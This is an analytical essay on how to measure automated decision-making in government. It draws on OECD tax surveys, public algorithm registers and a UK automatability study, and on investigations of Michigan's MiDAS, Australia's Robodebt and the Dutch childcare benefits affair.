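In Sydstad, the software only transferred applications to the case handling system, and case workers assessed them. The case workers said the software had made no difference. They had saved time mainly by no longer asking every applicant for full documentation. Managers wanted them to spend 30% of their time with clients, and some felt pressured into monthly meetings that not every client needed.

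Neither municipality's software seems to have issued decisions by itself, so both would probably report a fully automated share of zero. Yet work had changed much more in Västerby, where case workers had lost much of their discretion and job coaches may have gained some. The interviews can't show whether decisions became more accurate, and the researchers didn't speak to any applicants.

The two municipalities also show that a European overview can easily miss local automation. Dubois and Peroni report that people in Sweden must apply for minimum-income benefits in person and that no eligibility tests are automated. This doesn't match practice in Västerby or in the 16 municipalities that were already using software robots for social assistance in 2019.

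### Easy cases first

Agencies usually automate the easiest cases first, which leaves officials with a harder mix. The share of cases automated is therefore a poor measure of how much work software has taken over.

Suppose an agency receives 70 simple applications that take an official 10 minutes each and 30 complicated ones that take an hour each. Officials need 2,500 minutes to decide them all. If software takes over 60 of the simple applications, the fully automated share is 60%, but officials still need 1,900 minutes for the rest. Their work falls by only 24%, and the average time they spend on a case rises from 25 minutes to 47.5. Someone who saw only that average might conclude that the officials had become slower.

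Nav's figures for child benefit show a similar pattern. National applications took 15 days on average in 2025, but the roughly 45% that officials handled took 33, so the automated decisions must have taken almost no time. As with Sweden's parental benefit, the difference overstates how much time automation saved.

Automation can also raise the refusal rate among the cases left to officials. Nav refused 5% of child benefit applications in 2025. If software had made only awards, and officials had handled every application with a link to another country, officials would have refused about 10% of the applications they decided. They could then look stricter than in earlier years even if they treated each kind of case as before.

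The effect also limits how much discretion officials lose as the automated share rises, because software takes over the cases in which they had the least room for judgement. Norway, for example, doesn't allow automatic decisions that involve discretionary conditions, so case workers decide who qualifies for disability benefit and software then calculates the amount. A rise in the share from 20% to 60% might therefore remove less discretion than a later rise from 60% to 80%, if the later one reached cases that officials used to decide differently.

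An agency that has run out of easy cases can try to make the rest easier to automate, for example by changing the application form. Enqvist warns that forms designed for software to process may leave claimants too little room to explain their circumstances. She argues that agencies should let people describe their situation in free text and take account of what they write. Removing the free-text field might raise the automated share without making the cases any simpler.

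Governments can also change the law. In 2016, Norway changed how it calculates sickness and family benefits, partly to reduce discretion and make digitalisation easier. According to an annex to a 2025–26 recommendation published by Stortinget, Norway's parliament, complex rules could leave Nav with too little automation and require manual processes. The government has appointed a committee to propose changes to the National Insurance Act. Simpler rules may make decisions faster and more accurate, but they can also remove exceptions that some people depend on.

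Despite automation, Nav's benefits staff grew from 2,632 full-time equivalents in 2024 to 2,749 in 2025, and the backlog grew from about 221,000 cases to 242,000. Staffing for child benefit fell only slightly, from 142 to 137. Agencies often say that automation lets officials spend more time on complicated cases and people who need help, but Dubois and Peroni found hardly any documented evidence of how agencies had used the time and money they saved.

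## Government surveys and public registers of algorithms

In 2024, the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, surveyed tax administrations about their use of technology. About 77% said they processed income tax returns and sent out assessments without human intervention when a return met set criteria. None said it used AI to make fully automated final decisions.

Both answers can be true because fixed rules are enough to produce most tax assessments. But someone who saw only the second answer could easily conclude that officials still examine every return. International surveys cover many more countries than audits and agency reports do, but they count administrations, and public registers count algorithms. A UK study by the Alan Turing Institute counts transactions, but it only estimates how many could be automated and doesn't measure how many already are.

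### Who answers the surveys

More than 100 tax administrations completed the 2024 survey on digitalisation. The OECD's *Tax Administration Digitalisation and Digital Transformation Initiatives* (2025) covers the 54 that belong to its Forum on Tax Administration, which brings together senior tax officials from OECD and other countries.

The OECD and four partner organisations also run the International Survey on Revenue Administration (ISORA). In the round that began in September 2024, 164 administrations answered questions about the 2023 fiscal year. The OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025) uses answers from 58 of them and some results from the digitalisation survey. The OECD did not validate either set of answers, so both are self-reported.

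ISORA sorts administrations by whether they use AI, are introducing it, or do neither. An administration with a single chatbot therefore counts the same as one that uses learned models in every department. The count also ignores size, so China's administration has the same weight as Malta's.

In some countries, the administration that answers the survey isn't the one that makes the decisions. The Swiss answers cover only the Federal Tax Administration, which supervises income tax. The cantons and municipalities assess the tax, and the survey leaves them out.

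The surveys count administrations partly because the OECD wants to help tax officials compare how they organise their work, and a list of who uses which technology serves that purpose. Many administrations would also struggle to supply volumes. In ISORA, 37 jurisdictions could give the number of taxpayer enquiries made by phone for both 2014 and 2023, but only 14 could give the number made by letter.

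ISORA already collects enough data to calculate the share of tax returns filed electronically. The survey could add a question about how many assessments were issued without an official examining the return. Germany could answer from its *Autofallquote*, but many other countries might have to leave the question blank.

### 69%, 72% and over 90%

People quote different figures for the share of tax administrations that use AI. In ISORA, 40 of the 58 administrations (69.0%) used it in 2023, another 14 (24.1%) were introducing it, and the remaining four were doing neither.

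In a set of OECD slides, *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations*, Stenbøg (2026) adds the two groups together and gets 93.1%. An OECD article on the history of tax technology rounds this to "over 90%".

The 72% comes from the digitalisation survey. The OECD's *Welcome to the tech-enabled tax administration of the future* (2025) gives it as "more than 70%", and Mastroiacovo's *Techno-efficiency helps the IRS, but must guarantee rights*, an article in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, gives 72%. A fourth figure, from Pinner's *Over 75% Of OECD Tax Authorities Using AI, Report Says* (2025), excludes the forum's non-OECD members.

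| Figure | Year | Who is included | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 2023 | 58 administrations in ISORA | They use AI |
| 72% | 2024 | 54 forum members | They use AI |
| Over 75% | 2024 | OECD countries only | They use AI |
| Over 90% | 2023 | ISORA | They use AI or are introducing it |

The surveys found that 69% of administrations used AI in 2023 (40 of 58) and 72% in 2024 (39 of 54). This difference isn't evidence that AI use grew, because the later survey found one fewer user in a smaller group. Either figure, quoted with its year, is a better measure of how many administrations use AI than the figure of over 90%, which includes administrations whose systems were not yet running.

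The growth over a longer period is much larger than these differences. In 2016, 8.6% of administrations used AI, and in 2018, 29.8% did. Some of the increase may be relabeling, since an administration that had used a statistical model for years might have started calling it AI once the term became popular. But relabeling seems unlikely to explain most of a rise from 9% to 69%.

### What tax administrations use AI for

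AI is most commonly used to detect tax evasion and fraud. *Tax Administration 2025* reports a figure of 74.4% for this use and 64.1% for risk assessment. Stenbøg gives figures for three other uses, and Mastroiacovo reports that nobody uses AI to make final decisions fully automatically.

These percentages appear to be shares of the 39 administrations that use AI, not of all 54, because only shares of 39 match whole numbers of administrations. For example, 29 out of 39 is 74.4%, but no whole number out of 54 gives that result. Bloomberg Law's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025) also describes its enforcement figure as a share of the countries that use AI. On this reading, only about half of all the forum's members use AI to detect fraud.

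| Purpose | Share of AI users | Implied number | Share of all 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tax evasion and fraud | 74.4% | 29 | 54% |
| Risk assessment | 64.1% | 25 | 46% |
| Virtual assistants | 59% | 23 | 43% |
| Helping officials make administrative decisions | 43.6% | 17 | 31% |
| Recommending actions | 41% | 16 | 30% |
| Making fully automated final decisions | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Many of the systems behind these figures have little to do with deciding what anyone owes. Ireland's tax authority trained a model to sort taxpayers' enquiries and send them to the right team. The model sorts 97% of enquiries correctly, whereas taxpayers choosing a category from a menu got fewer than 65% right. Japan's tax agency uses a model to predict when people with unpaid tax are most likely to answer the phone.

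The 17 administrations that use AI to help officials make decisions are more relevant. But the survey results don't show how much of a case officials read or how often they reject the software's suggestion, and some may approve almost everything with a click.

### Why "none" is compatible with millions of automatic decisions

In her summary of the OECD's report, Mastroiacovo writes that no administration lets AI make final decisions, which she calls reassuring. It probably is for someone worried about learned models setting people's tax bills, but not for someone worried about officials disappearing from decisions.

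The same survey asked which online services respond automatically, without human intervention, when a case meets set criteria. The OECD's results show how common this is:

- 76.9% of administrations automatically process personal income tax returns and send out the assessments. For company tax the figure is 64.8%, and for value added tax (VAT) it is 74.0%.
- 48.1% automatically tell people whether they can pay their income tax in instalments.
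- 26.9% automatically accept or reject requests for more time to file or pay income tax.

The last two are also administrative decisions, and both can go against the taxpayer.

An administration could replace every official who assesses tax with a rule-based system and still truthfully report that AI makes none of its final decisions. In Sweden, for example, software issued about 6 million income tax decisions in 2019 under fixed rules, and such a report would count none of them.

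On their own, the AI figures can be misleading about how much a government has automated. Suppose country A's tax administration has a chatbot and a learned model for detecting fraud, but officials examine all 10 million returns before issuing an assessment. Country B's tax administration has no AI, but its rule-based software decides 9 million of its 10 million returns without human involvement. The fully automated share is zero in A and 90% in B, yet the survey would list A as an AI user and B as a non-user.

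The question about automatic assessments would correctly distinguish the two countries. But country B would give the same answer if its software decided only 9,000 returns, so the 76.9% can't be converted into a share of decisions either. Germany and Sweden both assess income tax automatically, but the automated share is about 17% in Germany and 90% in Sweden.

ISORA also covers robotic process automation, software that repeats routine steps an office worker would otherwise do on a computer. The share of administrations using it rose from 22.8% in 2018 to 60.3% in 2023. This software is closer to the kind of automation auditors have counted, but it may do no more than copy data from one system to another.

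The word "final" also matters because a learned model may have chosen which returns an official would see, even if fixed rules then made the final decision on the rest. If 25 administrations use AI in risk assessment and about 40 send out income tax assessments automatically, at least 11 of the 54 must do both. The published percentages don't show whether they do both on the same returns.

In Italy, taxpayers can enter a two-year agreement with the tax authority in advance. Mastroiacovo argues that the published explanation of the algorithm behind these agreements is too hard to follow to rule out discrimination. A taxpayer might care more about how such an algorithm works than about whether the survey would classify its result as a final decision.

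### The OECD's survey of whole governments

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a chapter of its *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, covers much more than tax. It draws on a survey of 36 OECD countries about 2023 and 2024. Germany and the United States did not take part.

The unit is even larger here, because one answer stands for an entire central government. The survey groups AI use into four activities:

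| Activity | Countries using AI, 2023 survey | Countries using AI, 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 of 33 | 31 of 36 |
| Public services | 22 of 33 | 27 of 36 |
| Policymaking | 11 of 33 | 13 of 36 |
| Oversight and accountability | Not asked | 12 of 36 |

Of the 36 countries, 35 use AI for at least one of these. Part of the growth since 2023 may come from the larger sample. Greece, the Slovak Republic and Switzerland were missing from the earlier survey, so they could account for up to three of the five additional countries that use AI in public services.

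The categories "internal processes" and "public services" could include a benefit decision, but they could also include a chatbot or a tool for drafting tenders. None of the survey's categories would include a rule-based system, however many decisions it made. The survey therefore does not show how many decisions governments make without an official. The OECD comes closest when it observes that governments using generative AI, which produces text and other content, have preferred to support their staff rather than fully automate decisions.

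Governments also know little about what their AI systems achieve. Only 10 of the 36 countries had measured the financial or other effects of even one use of AI. Four had done so across a whole sector, and six across government. Yet half of the countries said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of possible savings or efficiency gains, so at least eight said this without having measured the effects of any of their own systems. They may be using studies from elsewhere or suppliers' estimates, and the OECD questions how robust the evidence is.

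Measuring these effects wouldn't necessarily show what share of decisions is fully automated. An agency could find that a system saves 10,000 hours a year without recording how many cases no official handled. But to find that out, the agency would have to compare how officials handled cases before and after it introduced the system, and that often requires the same records.

Checks on systems already in use are also uncommon. The OECD found that 14 countries require a risk assessment before agencies introduce AI systems, while 11 audit them afterwards. The earlier assessment is only a prediction of how a system will be used, so a later check is needed to detect whether officials have gradually stopped examining the cases it flags.

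### Public registers of algorithms

A public register lists the algorithms that government bodies use. It could be a good starting point for counting automated decisions because it could help identify which agencies to ask, something Sweden's auditors had to work out for themselves.

However, the OECD found an open register in only six of the 36 countries: Canada, Estonia, France, Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. These six also have a law or standard on what agencies disclose. Another 25 countries have neither. The United States is missing from these figures, although its federal agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses.

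The Dutch Algorithm Register lists more than 1,300 algorithms. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard had 131 records when the OECD wrote its report. Estonia's central repository lists almost 170 uses of AI at nearly 60 institutions.

The number of entries in each register doesn't show which government is more automated. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, yet its repository has more entries than the UK's register. One agency might list a benefit system as a single algorithm, while another lists ten components of a similar system separately. The size of a register probably depends at least as much on who must report and what they must include as on how much software a government uses.

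Registers probably have gaps even where reporting is supposed to be compulsory. All six countries with an open register also keep a central list of AI uses, but only Canada and Estonia require agencies to contribute to it. Contributing is optional in the other four, although the OECD also says that the UK standard requires public bodies to disclose their tools. The OECD doubts that registers built on optional lists are complete.

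A register can include most of a government's systems and still miss most of its automated decisions. If Sweden had a register that left out only the three agencies that make most of the government's automated decisions, it would include 59% of the automated processes but only 20% of the automated decisions.

A register can miss even more systems because of how it defines an entry. All the automated decision-making systems in the Swedish audit were rule-based, so an inventory limited to AI would miss every one of them. The Dutch and British registers use the broader term "algorithm", which can cover fixed rules, but an official who sees the register as a list of AI systems may not think to report an old program that calculates benefits.

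According to the OECD, Dutch entries include details such as an algorithm's purpose and whom to contact. UK records state who is responsible for the algorithm, what it does, what risks it may pose, and how the organisation reduces them. These details could help a researcher find which authority sets the rules for a particular system, so they are useful for the argument about concentrated control. They are less useful for measuring the share of decisions that are automated.

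To calculate the share of decisions made without human involvement, a researcher would need each record to give the number of decisions in a year and the number that took effect before any official examined the case. A general statement that staff review the results would not be enough, because it could also describe staff who only click to approve results or spot-check them later.

Canada's impact assessments are more relevant because they specifically concern automated decision systems. Federal departments must complete one and publish the results before they start using such a system. This timing helps prevent harm, but a department doesn't yet know how many cases the system will decide or how often officials will step in, so someone would have to add those figures later to count the decisions.

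French law requires agencies to tell people when a decision about them was based on an algorithm, and to explain it. An agency that does this consistently has to know which decisions involved an algorithm, as Kela does in Finland. Counting these notices could give a better total than a register, although they might also cover decisions in which an official took part.

### How many UK transactions software could handle

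*AI for bureaucratic productivity*, a 2024 Alan Turing Institute study by Straub, Hashem and colleagues, estimated that the UK's central government carries out about 965 million transactions a year for the public through 377 services. About 143 million of these involve a decision, and the study classes 84% of those, or roughly 120 million, as highly automatable.

The researchers had no official list of services, so they used one that civil servants maintained voluntarily. They looked for each service's number of transactions in government performance data, most of which ended in 2017, and found figures for only 118 of the 377 services. For the rest, they estimated transactions with a statistical model based on the type of service and the number of visits to its web page.

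The 118 services with recorded figures account for 866 million of the 965 million transactions, and the other 99 million are modelled. Errors in the model therefore make little difference to the total, but they could make much more difference to the number of decisions. A single service that tells people whether a vehicle is taxed accounts for more than 600 million transactions, many of them from cameras that read number plates, and none of these is a decision. Only 143 million transactions involve a decision, and in the worst case these would include all 99 million modelled ones. The modelled proportion is probably much lower, since most of the busiest services had recorded figures.

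The researchers then worked out what officials have to do for each of the 201 services that involve a decision. They looked at each service's web page, followed the steps an applicant would take, and inferred the work on the government's side. They chose tasks from an international list of 193, such as checking information or filing documents, and assigned about seven to each service on average. Earlier research on jobs had classed each kind of task as routine or non-routine. After rescaling, the score for a service is simply:

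**Automatability score = routine tasks ÷ all tasks**

A service is highly automatable if its score is at least 75%. Of the 201 services in the study, 149 reached this level and only one scored below 50%.

This threshold is much too low to predict full automation. Suppose a licence application involves six routine tasks and two that require judgment. The service scores 75%, so it counts as highly automatable. But if an official has to do the two judgment tasks for every application, no application will be fully automated. Only 66 of the services, about a third, consist entirely of routine tasks. Others could be fully automated for some applicants if the non-routine tasks arise only in difficult cases.

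The score also gives every task equal weight, so filing a document counts as much as deciding whether someone is telling the truth, though the second may take far longer and determine the result. The researchers acknowledge this and say they worked without help from the staff who provide the services. Those staff might have told them about tasks that applicants never see.

The study also does not separate future automation from existing automation. Straub and colleagues say they have no measure of how much of the work software already does. If software already handled 100 million of the 120 million highly automatable transactions, the 84% would be the same as if it handled none. They calculate that saving one minute on each of these transactions would free about 1,200 years of working time annually, but the saving would be much smaller if officials no longer handled most of them.

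The study assumes that services which only provide information are already fully automated. Counting every transaction except the 143 million decision-based ones as automated would give an automated share of 85%, mostly because of the vehicle tax check. That figure would be almost no help in judging whether officials still decide benefits, visas or licences.

The figure of 143 million is also probably far too low a count of decisions. It covers new applications but not the work of maintaining existing arrangements. The study includes about 444,000 new claims a year for personal independence payment, a disability benefit, but not the decisions on almost 1.4 million existing claims. The study also leaves out local government and the health service. Sweden's audit counted 148 million decisions at just 13 agencies in a country of about 10 million people, which suggests a full count for the UK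 would be many times higher.

The study also assessed whether generative AI could help with 20 services that scored below 75%. It found high potential for one, landlords' exemptions from energy efficiency rules, and medium potential for 14. The researchers take this as a sign that more work could be automated. But their rating covers any benefit from the technology, including help for an official who still makes the decision. Using AI to summarise a file for a visa officer would count, though it would not increase the number of fully automated decisions.

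Evidence from other countries shows that the task score is a poor guide to what governments automate. Benefits and childcare are among the lowest-scoring UK topics, yet software makes most child benefit decisions in Norway, where a population register already holds most of the facts. A British researcher looking at an application page would see the tasks officials do under the current rules, and could easily miss that better records or a simpler law would make some of those tasks unnecessary.

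## Investigations of failed benefit systems

Between October 2013 and August 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment agency decided that tens of thousands of people had committed benefit fraud, without any official looking at their cases. When the agency later reviewed these findings, it reversed 85% of them.

Public registers and government surveys contain very little information about whether automated decisions are correct. Investigators of failed systems check this, and they can often obtain internal documents showing who wanted the system and who warned against it. Three well-documented failures can be used to test whether the share of decisions that were fully automated would have given any warning.

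| | Michigan's MiDAS | Australia's Robodebt | Dutch risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | October 2013 to August 2015 | July 2015 to November 2019 | April 2013 to November 2019 |
| Origin | State agency under Governor Rick Snyder | Officials proposed it, cabinet approved it | Benefits agency, as an anti-fraud measure |
| Scale | 62,784 fraud findings that nobody appealed | Over 400,000 people, A$1.73 billion in debts | Nearly 93,000 applications selected |
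| Who decided | Software in most cases | Staff at first, then mainly software | Officials |

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. Two years earlier, according to the news site Bridge Michigan, Governor Snyder had signed laws restricting eligibility for unemployment benefits. MiDAS could identify suspected fraud, find the claimant guilty and set the penalty, although it referred some cases to an investigator. The agency's announcements don't describe how staff handled suspected fraud before 2013.

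To detect fraud, the agency had to know whether people had worked in the weeks they claimed benefits. Employers often reported wages only by quarter, so the agency spread the total evenly across the quarter. Someone who worked through January, lost the job and claimed benefits in February and March would appear to have earned wages in all three months. The software also lacked data it needed. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a major fault in how the $47 million system imported information.

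Few people appealed. Appeals settled 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, or about 7%. Many people may not have known about the accusation in time to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to notify people properly in 2014. The agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, growth that MIRS News Service links partly to MiDAS.

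Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing computer-only fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, and allowed only trained staff to make them from then on. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement that formalized this change and resolved a federal lawsuit. In 2019, a later governor appointed Steve Gray, a claimants' advocate who had helped expose the system's flaws, to run the agency.

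### Error rates with and without human involvement

In 2016, the agency reviewed 22,427 of the cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Sander Levin, a member of Congress, called for a review of all the remaining cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports. The agency published its final results the following August, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

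| How the agency made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By software, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings that nobody appealed | 62,784 | 70% |

The comparison is informative because all the cases started in the same software during the same two years, and the same agency later reviewed them. The gap is also too large to be due to chance.

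The two percentages could understate how much investigators helped, because the agency reviewed only findings of fraud, so the table omits people whom investigators cleared at the time. Suppose MiDAS sent an investigator 100 accusations, of which 85 were wrong. If the investigator dropped 73 of the wrong ones and upheld the remaining 27 accusations, 12 of those 27 findings, or 44%, would still be wrong. This is the error rate Michigan found, even though the investigator in this example caught 86% of the false accusations.

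This calculation assumes that the cases sent to investigators were similar to those the software decided alone, but nobody assigned the cases at random. MiDAS may have referred cases in which the claimant had replied or the employer had sent more detailed records, and those accusations might have been sounder from the start. In the extreme case, investigators would have approved everything, and the whole gap would come from how MiDAS sorted the cases. An experiment would have sent a random half of the suspected frauds to investigators and left the rest to the software.

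A reversal also doesn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Software can detect an overpayment by comparing figures, but it needs other evidence to establish intent, and Michigan had automated a decision that depended on intent.

The cases that staff handled had a different main cause of error, the averaging of quarterly wages. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report from May of that year, states that the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases that had some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding relied on averaged wages. Without those reversals, the reversal rate would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%. Staff involvement gave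 people little protection from wage averaging, presumably because the staff were applying it too.

Michigan's figures also show that human involvement is hard to count even afterwards. In May 2017, the agency described a little over 20,000 cases as computer-only and about 28,000 as having some staff involvement. By August, it counted 40,195 as computer-only and 22,589 as having some staff involvement. The fully automated share of fraud findings was about 44% on the earlier figures and 64% on the later ones. The agency had reviewed more cases by August, but this can't explain why the group with staff involvement shrank, and the agency gave no reason for the change.

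Either figure would have been a clear warning in 2013 if the agency had published it for fraud findings alone. The change could easily have gone unnoticed in a figure for all its decisions on unemployment claims, because most of those decisions were routine.

### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Before 2015, compliance officers at Australia's Department of Human Services manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year to check whether people had been overpaid benefits. The figure comes from the report of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into Robodebt, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes. Officers could find out when a person had earned the money, but Robodebt replaced their work with a calculation based on annual income from tax records.

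Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax records showed only a yearly total, so the scheme divided it evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. This works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but the earnings of many people on benefits vary.

For example, suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she has no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income over A$100, the calculation reduces her entitlement by A$450 a fortnight and produces a debt of A$5,850. She owes nothing, but she now has to prove it, perhaps with payslips from several years ago.

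The Royal Commission found that Robodebt produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The scheme's mathematics was very simple, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's report as describing "a system of business rules", so Robodebt was a rule-based system, not AI.

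Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Jones's opinion article *Fearful and forceless* puts the number at 433,000. That would be about A$4,000 per person and roughly 100,000 people a year, around five times the number of files officers used to review. The government had hoped to do far more, aiming to carry out as many checks in a week as the department usually did in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*.

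The share of debt decisions that were fully automated would have tracked Robodebt's harm only loosely. BTW Media points out that staff carried out the first version manually in 2015, an online version followed in 2016, and later versions involved staff more. The automated share would probably have been close to zero in the first year, risen sharply with the online version and then fallen somewhat, but the department used income averages throughout. The number of debts the department raised would have been a better warning of the harm.

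### Why the warnings about Robodebt did not stop it

Officials at the Department of Human Services designed the scheme. In February 2015 they put it to ministers Marise Payne and Scott Morrison, according to a passage from the Royal Commission's report that North Coast Voices reproduces. Cabinet then approved it as a budget measure.

The Department of Social Services had already given a warning by then. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for checking payments at Human Services, knew about the warning from 2014 but misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the cabinet submission. The people who might have objected before the scheme began therefore lacked accurate information about it.

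By the end of 2016, the public was heavily criticising the scheme, but the government continued it for another three years, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated the scheme in early 2017, and Serena Wilson, another senior official, intentionally misled him. In 2018, the head of Human Services raised concerns about the scheme's legality with the department's chief lawyer.

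Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals also ruled against income averaging many times. Such a ruling helped the person who brought the case but didn't change the software, which could keep producing the same kind of debt for everyone else until someone with authority over the scheme changed the rules.

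In November 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020, it reduced all debts that relied on averaging to zero, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised. The government also settled a class action that year, and the Federal Court approved the A$112 million settlement in 2021.

These events only partly support the argument that officials restrain their superiors. The compliance officers who might have questioned individual debts had largely gone, which fits the argument. But senior officials had come up with the scheme themselves, so ministers didn't need to overcome resistance from the top of the department. Two of those officials also deceived the people who were supposed to check the scheme.

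### What Australia has done since the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. In November, the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits. The government's response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "neither fair nor legal".

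Holding individuals responsible took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate them. It opened an investigation in April 2025 and published the results in March 2026. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Withnell and Wilson engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not. The NACC didn't refer either official to prosecutors because key admissions it had obtained are not admissible in a criminal trial. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC attributed Morrison's failure to recognise misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

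In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to SBS News, so the average share would be A$3,800. Services Australia says in *New robodebt class action settlement* that the first payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and that people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

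There are still no general rules for automated decisions. The government finished consulting on a legal framework in January 2025 but by November 2026 had not said when it would publish a draft, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, from the Vietnamese news agency's Tin Tức TTXVN. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026. It would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them, explain the basis for it and offer a review.

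According to the same article, the Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, has warned about a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. The centre says the tool often underestimates what people need and that assessors are not allowed to correct its results. If so, their role would not count as meaningful human involvement under the UK regulator's draft guidance.

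### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

According to government documents, the software in the Dutch affair chose which applications officials would check, and the officials decided what happened to them. But people often describe the affair as software accusing families of fraud. Recanati (2024), for example, writes in *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms* that an algorithm incorrectly accused more than 20,000 families.

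Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) explains how the selection worked. The Dutch benefits agency, then part of the tax administration, developed the model in 2013 for housing and childcare benefits. Its staff trained the model on thousands of applications that officials had already checked, to find which characteristics were associated with errors. Each month, before payments went out, the model gave every draft decision a score from 0 to 1. More than 90% scored below 0.2. The agency sent officials as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time to handle.

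This was therefore a risk filter that used machine learning. One of its indicators was Dutch nationality, and not having it raised an applicant's risk score. A deputy ombudsman questioned this in 2013. After the agency explained its approach, he concluded that the rules weren't discriminatory by design but could be in practice. The indicator stayed in the childcare model until October 2018. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found its use unlawful and discriminatory.

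The officials who received the applications did not know the score or why an application had been selected. They checked whether each applicant met the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. Until the end of 2019, they applied the law very strictly. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), an official could stop a family's childcare benefit and demand the money back because the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution or because some information was missing, sometimes after the agency itself had lost the documents.

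The model selected about 67,000 housing benefit applications and 26,000 childcare applications. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them. The government later recognised about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people involved as victims of the affair.

The agency then examined whether officials had treated these people more harshly than others. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compared applications selected by the model with applications that reached officials by other routes. For childcare benefit, the comparison group was people the agency checked because they received large amounts. Excluding a group chosen because they were recognised victims, the researchers found 146 victims among 500 people selected by the model and 145 among 500 in the comparison group.

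This strongly suggests that the way officials handled cases caused much of the harm, however the cases reached them. If an applicant didn't fully answer a request for documents, the law required the agency to send a reminder before stopping the benefit. Officials sent one to only 71 of the 221 such childcare applicants in the model's group, and to 14 of 197 in the comparison group.

The study has limits. The agency's own staff examined the files, although two outside professors validated the design and results. The comparison group for housing benefit was unsuitable. The researchers didn't judge whether the model's selections were justified, so their results don't rule out discrimination in how it selected people. A model that sends more foreign families to harsh officials harms them even if the officials treat everyone they see the same way.

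The agency stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the officials to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints, not because of concerns about discrimination. Managers formally abandoned it in July 2020 because it didn't comply with data protection law.

The share of decisions that were fully automated would have shown almost nothing of this. About 583,000 households received childcare benefit, according to an investigation report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority. The model selected fewer than 4,000 childcare applications a year on average, less than 1% of the number of households. If software had decided all the others, the automated share would have stayed high and steady while officials took benefits away from families among the selected cases. A rise in the share would have meant only that officials handled fewer families'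 cases.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has since set a stricter test for human involvement. Its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) says that officials must understand how an automated selection works and how it influences the final decision. The officials in the childcare cases, who didn't know why they had received a file, would probably have failed this test. Since they still examined each case, the decisions were partly automated.

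### What investigations can't show

The investigations in these three countries explain in detail how each system caused harm, and in Australia they also establish who misled whom. The anti-corruption investigators there questioned more than 40 witnesses and read thousands of documents. No survey or register could obtain such evidence. The dates are equally valuable because they show that an objection can be on record for years before anyone with the power to stop the system does, as in Australia, where the system was stopped about five years after the 2014 warning.

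But these investigations don't show how often automated systems fail. Parliaments, courts and journalists investigate systems that have gone badly wrong, and they are more likely to notice errors made by software than errors made by individual officials. Software makes the same mistake in thousands of cases, which gives lawyers a pattern to find and enough clients for a class action, while officials' mistakes are more scattered.

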